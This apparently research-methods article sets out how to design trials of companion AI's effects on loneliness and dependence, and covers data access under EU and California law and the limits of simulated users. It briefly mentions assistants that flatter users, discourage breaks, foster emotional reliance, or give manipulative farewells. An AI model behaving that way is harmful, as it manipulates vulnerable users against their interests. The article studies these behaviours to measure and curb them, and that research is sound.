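One explanation is that practical questions used to give people a reason to talk to someone. When the team asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. A trial that compares warm and cold assistants would not detect this effect, because people can get practical answers from either. In the French trial, people who talked to AI more also ate alone more often, which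 fits the same explanation.

The evidence for this explanation is still weak. About 42% of the answers described little or no change in social life, and 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because people spent less time on their devices. If less device time was the main reason for the effect, giving up YouTube for two weeks might have worked just as well. A third group that gave up a different app could test this. The effect was also no larger among people who had spent more time with AI each day, although they presumably had more time to gain. However, self-reported minutes are imprecise, and the effect may depend on how many questions people stop asking each other rather than how long they spend with AI.

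The size of the effect that Zhao and colleagues found is consistent with other research. Folk and Dunn's year-long panel also found only small links between chatbot use and isolation. The trials by Li and colleagues and by Guingrich and Graziano were too small to rule out an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, so their results do not contradict this finding.

Zhao and colleagues recommend designing assistants that encourage contact between people. Their trial varied access to AI, not its behaviour, so it did not test such a design. A company could test this by randomly giving some users an assistant that occasionally suggests asking a friend or colleague, and measuring whether those users do so.

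## Designing a longitudinal trial of companion AI

A longitudinal trial could test whether a companion that encourages offline contact leaves its existing users less lonely after six months than the same companion without that behaviour. The closest precedent is the Flourish trial in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, where loneliness fell faster among students who had the app. The app's chatbot suggested activities such as paying someone a compliment. But the other students were on a waiting list and had no chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of the suggestions from that of the rest of the app. To do that, researchers need a trial in which both groups keep a companion but only one group's companion makes suggestions. Three of the paper's six authors also have ties to the company behind the app.

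### The question and the two arms

The table sets out the trial's estimand.

| Part of the estimand | Choice |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults who have used the companion at least three days a week for three months |
| Change | At most once a day, in suitable conversations, the companion suggests contacting a particular person or joining something offline |
| Comparison | The same model, memory and tone, without those suggestions |
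| Outcome | Score on the eight-item UCLA loneliness scale |
| Time | Six months after assignment |
| Who counts | Everyone assigned, including people who ignore the suggestions or delete the app |

The result would apply to established users, not first-time users. Researchers could add a third arm in which the companion suggests solitary activities, such as a walk, as often as it suggests contact with people in the other arm. If both kinds of suggestion reduced loneliness equally, time away from the app would probably matter more than contact with people.

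Researchers can keep the arms similar by sorting people into blocks, then assigning them at random within each block. Zhao and colleagues based their blocks on how much people used ChatGPT and how old their accounts were. In a companion AI trial, blocks based on initial loneliness and use would give each arm about the same number of lonely heavy users.

### Checking that the behaviour really differed

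A model instructed to encourage people to see their friends may not do it, or the ordinary companion may already do it. If 25% of conversations contain such a suggestion in one arm and 20% in the other, a finding of no effect is only weak evidence about the effect of encouragement.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked their flattering and neutral models by testing them before the study, having another model judge a sample of the real conversations, and asking participants what the AI had been like. Participants' impressions are not enough by themselves. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people could easily tell whether the model remembered earlier conversations, rating its memory 83.6 out of 100 when it did and 33.0 when it did not. But among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated its memory 13 points higher than those with a cold one.

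Real conversations are an imperfect check too, because someone who starts seeing friends more often will talk to the companion about different things. Researchers should also send both versions the same set of test messages every month. They can then count the suggestions in each version's replies and check that the replies are still equally warm, long and flattering.

### What to measure and when

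| Time | Measures |
|---|---|
| Before assignment | Loneliness, time with other people, distress without the companion, difficulty cutting down, well-being and use |
| Months 1 and 3 | A shorter version of the same survey |
| Month 6 | The full survey, including the primary outcome |
| Month 9 | The full survey again, three months after both arms return to the ordinary companion |

Since all participants already use the companion, researchers can measure dependence before the AI's behaviour changes. The month-3 survey can show whether participants are seeing other people more, which is how the suggestions should work.

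The month-9 survey shows whether any benefit outlasts the suggestions. It may also pick up effects that were not visible at month 6. Zhao and colleagues found no clear difference in people's sense of competence or autonomy at the end of a two-week break from AI, but two weeks later both were 0.18 standard deviations higher in the group that had taken the two-week break.

### How many people the trial needs

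Let d be the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided 5% test, the number of people in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| Assumptions | People per arm |
|---|---|
| d = 0.30 | 175 |
| d = 0.10 | 1,570 |
| d = 0.10, adjusting for initial loneliness | 800 |
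| The same, with 20% dropout | 1,000 |

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is a sensible target because it is about the effect of two weeks without AI. It is small for any one person. In the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, initial loneliness had a standard deviation of 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 4, so this effect is about 0.08 points. That would be the average change if six in ten people changed one of their eight answers by one step.

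Adjusting for initial loneliness reduces the required sample because much of the variation in final scores was already there at the start. If initial and final scores have a correlation r, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.51, which cuts the sample from 1,570 to about 800 per arm. Allowing for 20% dropout by dividing by 0.8 raises this to 1,000 per arm, or 2,000 people in all.

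Both assumptions could be optimistic. Only 37.1% of the Character.AI users in the study by Zhang and colleagues returned after about a year, and at that rate the trial would need about 2,160 people per arm. The suggestions may also not reach everyone. If half of the participants rarely open the app and so get no benefit, an effect of 0.10 on the others becomes 0.05 overall, and the trial needs four times as many people.

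Rare harms are far beyond a trial of this size. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ in the share of people harmed, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise in a rare outcome from 1 to 2 cases per 1,000 people requires about 23,500 people per arm, for 80% power at the 5% significance level. A trial with 1,000 people per arm would expect one case in one arm and two in the other. Even if no cases occurred among 1,000 people, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. Studies of outcomes this rare need data from a large product in everyday use.

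### People who stop answering

Someone who deletes the companion should stay in the study, because the suggestions may have led them to delete it. When returning participants had given up chatbots, Zhang and colleagues similarly kept them in the main analysis and recorded their use as zero.

People who stop answering surveys are a harder problem. Zhao and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues both used full-information maximum likelihood, a method that uses every answer a person gave. It assumes that people who left would have fared like those who stayed and had given similar answers. That could easily be false here, because a suggestion to ring a friend may be painful for someone who has no friend to ring. If such people quit the study, encouragement will look better than it is.

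Researchers can calculate how much unequal dropout could matter by trimming the arm in which more people finished, as with survey responses in a live test. Suppose 85.9% of people finished in the encouragement arm and 74.3% in the other, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. If the behaviour never caused anyone to drop out, about 13.5% of the encouragement arm's finishers would have dropped out had they been in the other arm. They could be the loneliest finishers or the least lonely, and if scores were normally distributed, removing them would shift the arm's average by up to 0.25 standard deviations in either direction. An estimated effect of −0.10 standard deviations would then be compatible with a true effect anywhere from −0.35 to +0.15, before allowing for chance.

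If 80% of participants finished in one arm and 78% in the other, the range would be −0.16 to −0.04. The range stays below zero only if the completion rates differ by less than about 3.5 percentage points. This is a good reason to fund follow-up, including a one-minute survey for people who refuse the long one.

### Updates during the trial

Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that have tested a single feature for three months or more, so a six-month trial is long but realistic. Keeping the model unchanged for that long is harder. Ibrahim and colleagues used the same date-stamped version of GPT-4o throughout their study, but a company may have to replace a model during a trial because of a safety fault.

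If the company changes the model during the trial, it should update both arms on the same day and repeat the test messages. The comparison between arms remains fair, but what it measures may change. For example, if the new model encourages people to see friends without any instruction, the two versions become more alike and the later months provide little evidence about the instruction's effect. When participants join at different times, researchers can compare the effect on people who mostly had the old model with the effect on those who mostly had the new one. This comparison is weaker than the one between arms because those groups also took part at different times of year.

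### Vulnerable users and multiple outcomes

Encouragement might help people who have friends and hurt people who have none. To find out, researchers should choose one or two subgroups in advance, such as people who start out very lonely, and test whether the effect differs between them and everyone else. Finding a significant effect in one subgroup but not in the other doesn't show that the effects differ, because this can happen when they are nearly equal.

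Testing whether an effect differs between subgroups takes many participants. When two subgroups are the same size, detecting a difference of 0.10 between their effects takes four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of 0.10. Ibrahim and colleagues planned such tests and did not find that flattery affected people with weaker social networks more than others. But with about 340 people in each group and one measurement per person, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Flattery could have harmed vulnerable users considerably more than others without the trial showing it. Recruiting a larger share of lonely people would help, since they are the ones researchers most need to learn about.

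Registering the plan publicly before the trial stops researchers from picking the outcome or subgroup that looks best once they have seen the results. If a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes and the behaviour affects none of them, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 64%. The plan should therefore name a single primary outcome, loneliness at six months, and correct the other outcomes for multiple comparisons.

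Suppose three secondary outcomes have p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04. The *Holm* method, which Ibrahim and colleagues used, compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 3, the next with 0.05 ÷ 2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the first outcome passes. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method, which Zhao and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false findings among the findings, and all three outcomes pass. Holm is better when a single false claim would do serious harm, and Benjamini–Hochberg is better when the aim is to decide what to study next.

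### Several features or several doses

A two-arm trial is not always the best design. *MCMTC* (Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter, 2022) offers five questions for choosing a design, including how many components researchers want to test and whether timing matters.

A *factorial design* tests several features at once by assigning a group of people to each combination. Researchers could cross encouragement with memory, putting 500 of the 2,000 participants in each of four groups. Comparing the 1,000 people who get encouragement with the 1,000 who don't gives its average effect, and regrouping the same 2,000 people by memory gives the average effect of memory. But the effect of encouragement is averaged over companions with and without memory, so it may not match the effect in any real product. Testing whether memory changes the effect of encouragement takes about four times as many people as testing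 for an average effect of the same size.

Researchers can also vary the dose, for example by having the companion make a suggestion never, weekly, daily or in every conversation. Kirk and colleagues found the strongest attachment at a moderate dose of warmth, which a trial of only the two extremes would have missed. Comparing each dose separately with none would take about 1,000 people per dose. Fitting a smooth curve through all the doses would take fewer people, but the result would depend partly on the curve the researchers choose.

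### Randomising the same person many times

In a *micro-randomised trial*, each participant receives hundreds or even thousands of small random assignments. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the design with HeartSteps, an app that repeatedly chose at random whether to suggest a short walk, suggest a brief movement or send nothing. *Personalizing digital mental health* describes a 60-day trial in which people were randomly assigned each day to receive one of six kinds of supportive text message or none, and rated their mood three hours later.

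A companion could decide at random each evening whether to suggest contacting someone. If Y is 1 when the person sees or calls someone by the next evening and 0 otherwise, the effect of a suggestion on day t is

E[Y(past suggestions, suggestion today) − Y(past suggestions, none today)]

This design is good for learning when suggestions work, such as on weekends or after a bad day. It can't show whether they reduce loneliness over six months, because everyone gets a similar mixture. Qian and colleagues warn that people become irritated by frequent suggestions or stop noticing them, so a suggestion that works every other day may fail when it comes daily.

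Researchers could therefore use a micro-randomised trial to find the best timing, then test that timing in the six-month trial. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* is the protocol for a chronic-pain version of the chatbot app Wysa. It starts with a small four-week, two-arm trial to learn how often the situations that trigger a message arise, followed by a 12-week micro-randomised trial.

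### Crossover and staged rollout

In a *crossover trial*, each person gets both versions in random order and serves as their own comparison. If people's two scores correlate at 0.7, detecting an effect of 0.10 takes about 470 people in total, compared with 1,600 in the two-arm trial before dropout.

A crossover trial loses this advantage if the first version people use has lasting effects. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, call this *carryover* and give a vaccine as an extreme example. Suppose encouragement lowers loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations by helping people make friends, and the friendships last. People who get encouragement first are then equally lonely in both periods, while those who get it second show the full difference, so the average effect across the two groups is −0.05 instead of −0.10.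 The usual remedy is a *washout*, a gap long enough for the first treatment to wear off, but in this example the effect would last as long as the friendships.

A *stepped-wedge trial* fits a company that has already decided to launch the behaviour in stages. The trial randomises the order in which users get the behaviour. Everyone gets it eventually, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The units randomised are often clusters such as clinics or towns, but *The stepped wedge trial design* notes that they can also be individuals. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) advises careful adjustment for time, because the data with the behaviour come, on average, from later in the trial.

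If four groups start at months 0, 2, 4 and 6, only the first will have had six months of encouragement while another group is still waiting. The two middle groups, half of the participants, therefore contribute nothing directly to the six-month comparison. Hargreaves and colleagues also argue that when the main purpose is research, delaying the change for some people is ethical only if there is real uncertainty about whether it helps.

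### Withdrawing the companion to test dependence

The trial above tests encouragement, which is one of the companion's behaviours, so it can't show how people would cope without the companion. To test that, researchers can use a *randomised withdrawal design* from medicine. *Experimental designs for small randomised clinical trials* explains that all patients first take the drug, and researchers then randomly assign those who responded well to continue or to switch to a placebo. A companion has no convincing placebo, so people would know they had lost it.

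Stopping a treatment abruptly can itself cause problems. *Aripiprazole in the Maintenance Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* argues that a sudden stop may have triggered relapses in one trial of the drug, making it appear to prevent relapses even if it had no benefit. Distress at losing a companion AI is just as ambiguous, but in a study of dependence it is part of what researchers want to measure. They could compare abrupt withdrawal, a gradual reduction over four weeks and no withdrawal, and follow everyone for several months. Early distress that fades would point to a reaction to stopping, while loneliness that remains high would suggest that the companion had been meeting a need.

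A trial in which people stop using a companion should measure both what they lose and what they gain. *Trials evaluating drug discontinuation* (Kornder, Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 randomised trials of stopping a drug. The main outcomes concerned the illness the drug was meant to treat in 67 trials, the drug's drawbacks in 21, and both in only ten. For a companion, researchers might use an ordinary test of improvement to see whether people sleep better or see friends more without it, and a *non-inferiority* test to check that loneliness doesn't rise much. If they decide in advance that a rise of 0.10 standard deviations would be acceptable, the whole confidence interval for the rise must lie below 0.10. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a small trial can produce one even when people become much lonelier.

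### Consent, crises and stopping early

Before joining, participants need to know that the companion's behaviour will vary, who can see their conversations and what will happen when the trial ends. Researchers can still withhold the exact hypothesis until then.

The suggestions carry a risk, because the person a user mentions most may be an abusive former partner. Qian and colleagues explain that a trial can withhold prompts when they would be unsafe, such as a suggestion to exercise while someone is driving. The companion should likewise make no suggestion when abuse or a crisis comes up in a conversation.

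Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers, and people used it only for technical problems. But their participants had short weekday sessions. Companion users may write at three in the morning, and someone in crisis may not press a button. A six-month trial also needs to detect suicidal messages automatically, show details of local crisis services immediately and have a trained person on call. Both arms must have the same protection, and participants should know whether anyone is monitoring their messages in real time.

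An independent committee should review results by arm during the trial, using rules set in advance. If there were no real effect and the committee checked five times, stopping whenever the p-value fell below 0.05, it would wrongly find one about 14% of the time. A common solution is to stop early for benefit only if the p-value is below 0.001. The committee can use a less strict threshold for harm, because continuing puts participants at risk. Statistical rules are little use for suicide attempts and other rare events, so clinicians should review each case as it happens.

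Because the main trial recruits existing users, nobody has to lose a companion when it ends. A withdrawal trial does take companions away, and how it does so matters. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied Reddit posts about companions that had changed or disappeared. People who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, while those who thought a change could be reversed got stuck trying to fix it. The people who chose to leave may have shown more closure because they were readier to leave, but it takes little effort to give participants a clear date for the companion's return and a way to save their chats.

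A bonus for completing the break, like the one Zhao and colleagues paid, can also pressure people in distress to continue. Researchers could instead pay for completed surveys and let anyone have their companion back early without losing money. More people would then cut the break short, but the date they asked for the companion back would be a measure of dependence.

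## What outside researchers can study and what only companies can

An AI company can change how its assistant behaves for a random sample of all its users and keep others on the old behaviour for a year. It can also link users' conversations to years of their earlier and later use. Outside researchers can't do any of this without the company's help, but they can study volunteers and changes that are visible from outside.

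### Routes for outsiders

Outside researchers have the most flexibility when they build a chat website and recruit people to use it. Kirk and colleagues ran theirs on Llama, whose published weights let them adjust its warmth directly. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o, a commercial model that outsiders can pay to use but can steer only with instructions. Researchers can also keep an open-weight model unchanged for as long as they like, which avoids the risk that a company may retire the model mid-study.

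| Route | What it can estimate | Who it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits on the researchers' own chat website | Effect of an assigned behaviour over several weeks | People attached to a companion they already have |
| Paying users to stop | Effect of interrupting access | People who would refuse to stop |
| Donated chats with surveys | Links between behaviour and well-being, without random assignment | People who keep their chats private or have left |
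| Public posts around an update | Combined effect of everything in the update on what people post | Users who never post |
| A company's test on its own product | Effect of one behaviour on its users, for as long as the test runs | People who left before it began or use only rival products |

Outside researchers could get closer to the last row than they have so far. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to alter live social media feeds, and a similar extension could remove flattery from ChatGPT's replies before users see them. More simply, researchers could ask existing users to paste a randomly assigned instruction, such as "be less warm", into their settings. Either method would test a behaviour on established users in their own conversations, but both would miss people who don't volunteer, and a desktop extension would not affect the phone app.

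Outside researchers mostly can't detect rare harms, because doing so takes tens of thousands of participants. A large company can easily include that many users in a test, but the recruited trials described here all had far fewer.

### The OpenAI and MIT partnership

A partnership can in principle combine a company's data with a university's independence. The best-known example in this field is the pair of ChatGPT studies from 2025, for which the company and the university divided the work.

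| | Study of everyday use | Four-week trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | OpenAI | MIT Media Lab |
| Authors | Four from OpenAI as primary authors, seven from MIT as contributors | The same seven from MIT, followed by the same four from OpenAI |
| People | ChatGPT voice users | 981 recruits |
| Data | Conversation labels and survey answers, linked to OpenAI's internal user identifiers | Questionnaires and 31,857 conversations |

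OpenAI and MIT Media Lab say that the trial had ethics approval and that the researchers registered it in advance, but they do not say in their joint announcement who paid for it. The trial also depended partly on OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT, with special instructions for the two voice versions, and Fang and colleagues used the labellers and the measure of time spent that Phang and colleagues describe in the OpenAI-led paper.

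OpenAI published the labellers' instructions, so anyone can use them to label other conversations. But nobody outside the company can repeat the study of everyday use, because only OpenAI can connect a person's survey answers to their chats.

The partnership also left out the study that only a company can run, which is a randomised test on existing heavy voice users, with the same questionnaires. It only observed real users, and tested changes to the assistant on recruits who had agreed to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. Of those recruits, 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot and 69.6% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. A test on existing heavy users would have provided much more evidence about the people OpenAI was worried about.

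### Conflicts of interest

A company has an interest in finding that its product is harmless, and it can influence a study without altering any data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes "independence by permission", a model preferred by some platforms in which outside researchers propose hypotheses and the platform tests them.

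Their main warning comes from Meta's collaboration with about two dozen academics around the 2020 US election. Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms because of the election, which the published research did not mention. According to a later independent analysis, the research therefore made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are. One of Pierri's co-authors also worked on that analysis, so this is not a neutral account. But a trial of an AI assistant could have the same problem. If a company made its ordinary model less flattering during the trial, the random assignment would be sound, but the comparison would still be with a model that people don't normally use.

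Registering a study limits the choice of outcomes only if someone compares the paper with the registered plan. Registration also doesn't guarantee a good analysis. The ChatGPT trial was registered, but its first version still adjusted for usage. Independent analysis prevents the company from choosing the statistical model, but the analysts also need a record of every change to the product during the study.

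A commitment to publish matters most when a company runs many tests. Suppose a behaviour raises loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations, and a company runs 12 tests of it, each with a standard error of 0.05. About two of them will show a statistically significant harm. If the company publishes only the other ten, none of the published tests will show a statistically significant harm, even if each was run properly. To prevent this, the company would have to register every test, including those it runs without a university, and commit in advance to publishing the results.

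### What EU law opens up

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, may now give outsiders a way to reach company experiments. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the resulting duties apply from January 2027. One of these duties, under Article 40, concerns access to data.

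*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, sets out two ways to get data under Article 40. The first covers public data, such as posts on a social network, and is of little use for studying an assistant because most conversations with it are private. The second lets "vetted" researchers request data that only the company holds. According to the European Commission (2025), these researchers must belong to a research institution, study a systemic risk (a category that includes harm to mental well-being) and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They must also show that they are independent of commercial interests and disclose who is funding the work.

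The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data that researchers can request, including individual engagement histories, records of changes to moderation systems and "the results of A/B tests". Commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing a request, but they can lead to stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to work inside a secure system.

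So the law could give researchers experimental results, but it has three important limits.

The EU's designation of ChatGPT as a very large online search engine may not cover ordinary chats, because it rests on ChatGPT's search function, for which OpenAI reported 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessments, but they regard the question as open. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* reports that ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to receive such a designation, so dedicated companion apps were not covered when the Commission made its decision.

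Researchers are also limited to data that already exist. The regulation recognises that a company may not provide data because they don't exist, and the access rules don't oblige it to run a new experiment or ask its users about loneliness. For example, the results of the test that preceded the flattering GPT-4o update would show ratings and return visits, because that is what OpenAI measured. It might be better to request the records of which users were assigned which version. With those records and the users' later histories, researchers could compare the randomised groups on outcomes the company never examined, such as late-night use months later.

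The last limit is the application process itself. Pierri and colleagues took part in an 18-month pilot and expect the process to be slow, partly because researchers, regulators and platforms misunderstand each other. They also point out that researchers need data to win grants, but need grants to get through the application for data. Still, by September 2026 the research group AlgorithmWatch was using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

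### What California requires companies to report

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that run companion chatbots to report each year, starting on 1 July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The report may include only this information, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from it.

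A count of referrals can't show whether a chatbot is becoming safer. If a company makes 10,000 referrals one year and 15,000 the next, while its users grow from one million to two million, the rate falls from 10 to 7.5 per 1,000 users. The rate could fall because fewer users are in distress or because the company has become worse at noticing them. The law does not require companies to report the number of users, the model version or what happened to anyone after a referral.

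A second law, approved in September 2026, deals more directly with assistant behaviour. It requires companies that let children use companion chatbots to take reasonable measures to keep the chatbots from praising users excessively, discouraging breaks or encouraging emotional reliance (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Independent auditors must describe the testing behind these protections, and the first audits are due by 2029 for most large companies. The audit reports could contain experimental results, but the public will see only a high-level summary, and any full report that the state's Attorney General obtains is confidential.

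An earlier draft of the law would have required the Attorney General to set up a way for qualified researchers to see anonymised, aggregated audit data (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). The final law has no such provision.

California's rules for children's accounts may still help researchers by accident. From July 2027, these accounts will by default have no long-term memory, no push notifications and a limit of two hours a day, and only a parent will be able to change these settings. If companies apply the settings only in California, researchers could survey teenagers there and in other states before and after the change, and use difference-in-differences to estimate the combined effect of the settings. If companies apply them nationwide, researchers will have no comparison group.

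### Simulated users

Some researchers hope to get around their lack of access by having a language model play the user. They give the model a short description, such as "a 30-year-old man", have it talk to two versions of an assistant, and then ask it how it feels. This costs little, needs no permission and seems to solve the fundamental problem of causal inference, because the same simulated person can use both versions.

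*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model playing a user from a short description often doesn't play the same person in every conversation. The description leaves out almost everything about the person, so the model fills in the rest from the conversation. It may play a serious athlete if a health coach discusses exercise in technical terms, but someone who rarely exercises if another coach speaks more generally. The researchers call this *user drift*.

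In a real trial, the mix of people is the same whichever assistant they meet. If a is the assistant, x stands for a person's unstated traits and Y is the outcome, the average outcome for a given description is

real trial: Σₓ E[Y | a, x] × P(x | description)

simulation: Σₓ E[Y | a, x] × P(x | description, a)

The extra a in the second line causes the problem. Suppose people who live alone have a loneliness score of 6 and others have a score of 3, whichever assistant they use. If the model simulates someone who lives alone in 60% of conversations with a warm assistant but 30% of those with a formal one, the average score is 4.8 with the warm assistant and 3.9 with the formal one. Warmth seems to raise loneliness by 0.9 points, although it has no effect on anyone's score.

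To detect drift, Lin and colleagues use negative control outcomes, the same check that researchers use on chat logs. After each conversation they ask the simulated user about facts the assistant can't have changed, such as race or citizenship, and compare the answers using the *total variation distance*:

TVD = ½ × Σ_z |P(z | version 1, description) − P(z | version 2, description)|

Here z runs over the possible answers. A distance of 0 means the two sets of answers have the same distribution, and 1 means they don't overlap. In the example, asking whether the person lived alone last year gives ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Small samples make the distance look too large. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, 30 conversations per version would give an average distance of about 0.10 even without drift.

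The team tested six models in two kinds of experiment. In one, simulated people answered political survey questions after reading a leading statement. In the other, they discussed a book or film with an assistant that secretly favoured or disparaged it, then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. Most of the models drifted substantially. The two that the researchers considered least capable drifted very little in the film test, which the researchers attribute to a weaker ability to infer a person from context. If they are right, more capable models would be less suitable as test subjects. But one of those two, Gemma-3-4B, drifted the most in the survey test, so the explanation is uncertain.

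A more detailed description can reduce drift. Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about a missing trait after it has met each version. They add one of the answers, picked at random, to the description for both and repeat the process until the distance is small. Questions closely related to the experiment usually helped, while general facts such as income and education sometimes increased the drift at first. For GPT-OSS-20B, the method made little difference in the conversations about books and films. A low distance doesn't rule out drift in traits the questions don't cover, because a model can keep someone's citizenship fixed while changing how lonely they are.

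All the authors are linked to Google DeepMind, which funded the work, and their finding is inconvenient for any company that wants to test its assistants this way.

Even without drift, a simulation could not measure how an assistant affects people over months. A simulated user has no real friendships or habits for the assistant to change, and researchers can generate six months of its conversations in an afternoon. Its loneliness score is the model's prediction of what such a person would write, based on training data in which lonely people chose their own chatbots. Its predictions about the effects of a new kind of companion would therefore rest partly on the confounded evidence that a trial is meant to replace. Researchers could check these predictions only by comparing them with the results of long trials on real people.

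Simulated users are more useful for questions about the assistant. For example, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user, but the manipulative farewells they collected came from real products. Outsiders can run such checks every month on any assistant they can access, to build a public record of when its behaviour changed.
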